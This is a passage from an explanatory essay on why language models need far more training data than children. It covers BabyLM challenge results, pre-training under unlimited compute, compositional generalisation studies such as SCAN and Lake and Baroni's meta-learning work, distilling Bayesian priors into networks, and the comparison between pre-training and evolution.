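- Many entrants have tried presenting simple text before complex text. Orderings that people devised haven't produced consistent gains.
- Models trained on 4.3 million words did equally well on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations involving children or from Wikipedia.
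- No entry in 2024 or 2025 beat the organisers' own models that learned from pictures as well as text.
- In 2025 entrants could have a larger model respond to what their model wrote. The winner averaged 54.4 on language tasks, against 54.1 for the organisers' version, and Charpentier and colleagues judged that such interaction isn't yet as effective as simply training on text.

These are crude imitations of childhood, so they don't show that the real features of childhood are useless. But changes to the architecture or the training objective have done better. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. During training, the 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track hides more of the words it still predicts poorly. The winner in the larger track learns to restore text with varying proportions of its words missing.

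The organisers also retrained GPT-BERT under the 2025 rules, along with a plain GPT-2. These are the average scores on language tasks that Charpentier and colleagues report:

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| Best version of GPT-BERT | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Winning entry of 2025 | 58.3 | 58.4 |

Changing the objective and architecture together therefore improved on GPT-2 by about 8 points, but no 2025 entry in the larger track matched the previous year's winner.

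Progress in 2026 also looks gradual. The top model in the September snapshot scored 42.25 on an overall average that includes resemblance to human reading, and the best model from another team scored 41.80. Yang and colleagues report that an autonomous AI research system developed the top model. The last stage of training hid more of the nearby clues, so that the model had to use information from further back. For example, if someone in a passage moves a key from a drawer to a box, the familiar link between keys and drawers shouldn't be enough to fill the gap.

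Two of the year's designs build a bias into the network. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) has some attention heads pass on how two positions relate to each other, rather than what either contains. Its larger model beat the GPT-2 baseline on eight of nine measures in the 100-million-word track. Gülbahar and colleagues ran the same transformer block repeatedly, like the looped models in the previous section. Trained on 10 million words, their network averaged 46.2 on three tests, compared with 45.1 for the best ordinary transformer. More than 16 repetitions made it slightly worse. Recurrence seems to help when data are scarce, but a one-point gain doesn't suggest that it is the main thing transformers lack.

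### Spending computation instead of data

According to Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year while the computation used for pre-training quadruples. They asked how good a model trained on 200 million tokens could get if computation were unlimited. That is about one and a half times as many words as a person encounters in childhood.

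The usual methods soon fail. After too many passes through the text, or with too many weights, the model starts to fit accidents of its training data and gets worse on new text. Kim and colleagues found two remedies:

1. They increased weight decay to as much as 30 times its usual strength. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so the network keeps large weights only where the data repeatedly call for them. With this change, larger models kept getting better.
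2. They trained several models separately and combined their predictions. Each model probably picks up somewhat different regularities from the same text. Three models of 300 million weights did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

Together, the remedies would match ordinary training on 5.17 times as much data. This figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size, but much of the gain is available in practice. A single small model trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the benefit of combining them. When existing models were trained further on mathematics, the combined approach gave better results with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion.

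*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports a further gain from training on rephrased copies of the text. But if the model that does the rephrasing was trained on trillions of words, some of the saving in data comes from that earlier training.

Weight decay is a very general inductive bias that isn't modelled on the neocortex. The models of 2020 therefore needed so much data partly because of how they were trained. While text was plentiful, developers had little reason to get more out of each word. But a fivefold saving in data would only reduce a thousandfold disadvantage to about 200-fold, so it can't close the gap on its own.

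### Jumping twice

People seem to have an especially useful bias for composition, the ability to combine known parts in new ways. Anyone who understands "walk twice" and learns a new verb, "dax", knows at once what "dax twice" means.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested neural networks for this in 2018 with SCAN, a set of about 20,000 artificial commands and the actions they stand for. The command "walk left after jump twice", for instance, means JUMP JUMP LTURN WALK. "Twice" repeats the jump, "left" puts a turn before the walk, and "after" reverses the order of the two halves.

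Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on a random sample of commands, and the networks got over 99% of new commands right. When they instead trained networks on "jump" by itself and on every kind of command with the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run left", the best network got only about 1% of the commands that combined "jump" with other words. It had learned what "twice" does to each verb it had seen paired with "twice", but not a rule that it could apply to "jump".

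Daniel Furrer and colleagues at Google reported in 2020 that a transformer trained from scratch did about as badly as the recurrent networks. But a transformer pre-trained on ordinary text got nearly all of the "jump" commands right. Pre-training had supplied something the architecture lacked, though perhaps only the knowledge that "jump" and "walk" are the same kind of word. It helped little with commands that required longer sequences of actions than any in training.

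### Training a network to compose

Lake and Baroni went further in 2023. They trained a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights on a long series of small invented languages, in which made-up words stood for coloured circles or for ways of arranging them. One language might contain these examples:

- "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue.
- "lug fep" means blue blue blue.
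- "wif blicket dax" means green red green.

A learner who can combine word meanings can work out that "dax fep" means red red red and "lug blicket wif" means blue green blue. In the next language, "fep" might be a colour and "dax" might mean "repeat twice". Because the meanings kept changing, storing them in the weights was useless. To do well across all the languages, the network had to learn to work out each word's meaning from the examples and recombine the words.

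Lake and Baroni then gave one new language to 25 people and to the trained transformer. People got about 81% of the new combinations right and the transformer about 82%. The transformer also made some of the same kinds of error as people, such as putting the circles in the order of the words when a function word should have rearranged them. The researchers had deliberately included such errors in its training, which makes this similarity less impressive.

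The result refutes the claim that a standard transformer can't acquire a human-like bias towards composition, but the acquired bias can be narrow. The same method solved the "jump" problem in SCAN but got every item wrong when the answers had to be longer than those in training, and it failed completely on some new sentence structures. The transformer also needed about 100,000 practice languages before it could learn one from 14 examples. Lake and Baroni still designed the bias, but they did so by choosing the practice languages rather than by building it into the network.

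### Distilling a prior

Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths used a similar method to transfer a bias that they could write down exactly. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability a learner gives to each hypothesis before seeing any data. For example, a learner might see the strings "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb". One hypothesis allows one to five a's followed by the same number of b's, which makes 5 possible strings. The other allows one to five a's followed by one to five b's, which makes 25. If all permitted strings are equally likely, each example is five times as probable under the first hypothesis, so the three together are 125 times as probable. A learner who initially thought the first hypothesis ten times less likely than the second would now think it 12.5 times more likely.

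A Bayesian program can learn from a handful of examples in this way, but searching through the hypotheses is slow, and real English is too messy for it. A neural network can cope with English but normally has no such prior. McCoy and Griffiths trained the prior into a network as follows:

1. They drew an artificial language at random, with simpler languages more likely, as their prior specified.
2. A copy of the network trained briefly on a few strings from that language.
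3. They measured how well the copy predicted other strings from it.
4. They adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the same brief training would work better next time.

After training on about 25,000 languages, the network could learn new artificial languages from roughly as few examples as the Bayesian program needed, and in far less time. It could then train on real speech to children, where the prior improved its predictions only slightly. The network was recurrent, not a transformer, but the procedure doesn't require a recurrent network.

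Even if the neocortex has better inductive biases, we may not need an architecture like it, because a bias can be put in the starting weights of a generic network. But someone still has to know which bias to put there, and nobody can yet write down the prior that lets people learn physics.

### Evolution and pre-training

Pre-training might supply that prior without anyone specifying it by hand. On this view, pre-training should be compared with evolution and childhood together. Estimates of a child's training data usually leave out her ancestors' experience, and training on trillions of words may give a model some of what natural selection gave the child. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, has described pre-training as a crude version of evolution.

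Evolution and pre-training can't be passing on the same kind of thing, though. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 6 billion bits. By Ahmad's estimate, the neocortex alone has about 70 trillion synapses, nearly 12,000 for every bit. Evolution can pass on a way of learning, a rough plan of the wiring and some preferences, but not encyclopedic knowledge. Pre-training stores a great deal of that knowledge, and any general way of learning it also produces is a by-product.

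If pre-training replaces evolution, a pre-trained model should learn new things about as quickly as a person. The evidence is mixed. GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than people in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but the models that translated Kalamang gained little from the explanations in its grammar book.

Marblestone suggested, according to Transformer, that people are better mainly at learning what matters in the human world, which would make the human advantage less mysterious. There is good evidence for part of this. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple video game in which ladders looked like ladders and spikes like spikes, and had others play versions with such cues disguised. Disguising the cues increased the time people needed from about 2 minutes to more than 20, so much of their apparent speed at learning the game came from knowledge they already had.

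Ilya Sutskever has drawn the opposite conclusion from skills that are too recent for evolution to have prepared us to learn them. Our ancestors needed to see and walk, so inborn biases may explain why we learn those things easily. They didn't need algebra or programming, but people learn both from a few books and some exercises. He takes this as a sign that people simply have a better learning algorithm. The argument is strong but not decisive, because algebra may reuse older abilities, and people designed its notation and textbooks to suit human learners. Marblestone's explanation seems more convincing for faces and spikes than for what a mathematician learns over ten years in a field that didn't exist when she was born.

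Humans' ability to learn from less data may not matter much for most paid work. A company can collect a million examples of a common task, train a model once and run as many copies as it likes, whereas every human trainee has to learn the task from scratch. A model that needs 1,000 times as much practice as a human accountant can therefore still do the accounting for less money.

This doesn't work for a subject that little has been written about. Nobody can get a billion words of Kalamang, or of a theory that someone proposed last week. Using scarce text better would help, as it did with mathematics, but only if there is enough of it. Otherwise the model has to produce its own experience, as AlphaZero did, and that requires a quick way to check the results. In a new science, each check may be an experiment that takes months, and a learner that needs thousands of experiments will fall far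 behind one that needs ten.
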